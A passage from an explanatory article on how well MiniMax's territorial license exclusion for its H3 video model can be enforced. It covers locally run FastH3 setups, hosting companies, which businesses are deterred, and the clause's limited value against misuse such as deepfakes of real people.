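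Outside developers have also made the exclusion easier for individuals to ignore. In early August, Willison's MacBook took almost 45 minutes to make one clip. *FastH3 Live* later used FastH3 to generate about 15 seconds of video in 19 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, at a much lower resolution than H3's standard output. By 1 September, vLLM (2026) had described a server setup that produced finished videos faster than they played. None of these setups needs MiniMax's servers or their filters.

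### What hosting companies offer

American companies such as Comfy and fal openly sell hosted access to H3. Comfy is MiniMax's official reseller, so it presumably has permission for its own cloud service. fal supported H3 from the first day, so MiniMax probably knows about fal's version.

Hosting FastH3 is a more revealing case because somebody has to run the downloaded weights. MiniMax doesn't sell FastH3, so a company that offers it can't pass requests on to MiniMax's API. Wiro, a hosting company, offers FastH3 and tells customers that the model carries the H3 license. If that license is Wiro's only permission, it must run the model outside the four territories and refuse customers inside them. It is unclear where Wiro runs the model, whether it has a separate agreement with MiniMax, or whether it turns anyone away.

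None of the prominent companies hosting H3 is based in the EU or the UK. Customers there can use MiniMax's API or an American service, so a European company would need a good reason to negotiate its own license. The exclusion may also be deterring European hosting companies, which are the kind of business it can be enforced against.

### Whether deterring companies is enough

The user who pointed out that nothing stops downloads also predicted that "only companies will comply not to risk it", which is probably close to the truth. A person who runs H3 at home with no connection to MiniMax is almost impossible to detect, but a company has clients who ask how it made a video, investors who check its contracts and competitors who might report it. Many companies also use software that scans their products for restrictive licenses. At least one of MiniMax's other model licenses already appears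 in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalog for such scans.

A legal threat can deter these companies even if it would fail in court. A studio in Lyon may be unsure whether copyright protects weights, but the risk of an argument with a client's lawyers is enough to make it pay 70 cents for an API clip instead. For a developer with no business to lose, the same uncertainty is a reason to use the weights anyway.

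Whether this is enough depends on what MiniMax wants from the exclusion. If it wants to avoid authorizing American use of H3 during the studio lawsuit, the wording of the license provides much of that benefit, even if hobbyists ignore it. If it also wants companies to buy licenses, only the companies need to comply.

The exclusion is far less useful for preventing misuse, which is the concern MiniMax gives about losing control of the weights. A territorial clause is unlikely to deter someone who wants to make sexual deepfakes. Even when people respect the clause, it does little to protect likenesses, as *FastH3 Live* shows. The package includes a list of 503 characters that H3 can reproduce, mostly actors and their roles, and automatically draws from it to fill the stream. Its author asks users not to make sexual, defamatory or deceptive material and to label public streams as AI-generated.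 The territorial notice is prominent and correct, but a user in Brazil could truthfully accept it and still use the model to depict real people.

No lawsuit, takedown notice or public demand from MiniMax over the H3 license had come to light by early December. Private letters or refused applications might not become public, and four months is a short time to expect a court case. Still, MiniMax has publicly responded to people in the excluded territories by inviting them to apply. The nearest thing to enforcement is Nanonoble's counterclaim against the studios in California, which relies on the terms of the hosted Hailuo service. If the court accepts that the studios' investigators agreed to those terms by signing in, that would help MiniMax enforce its contracts with people who create accounts, but it would help much less against someone who downloaded H3 without clicking to accept any terms.
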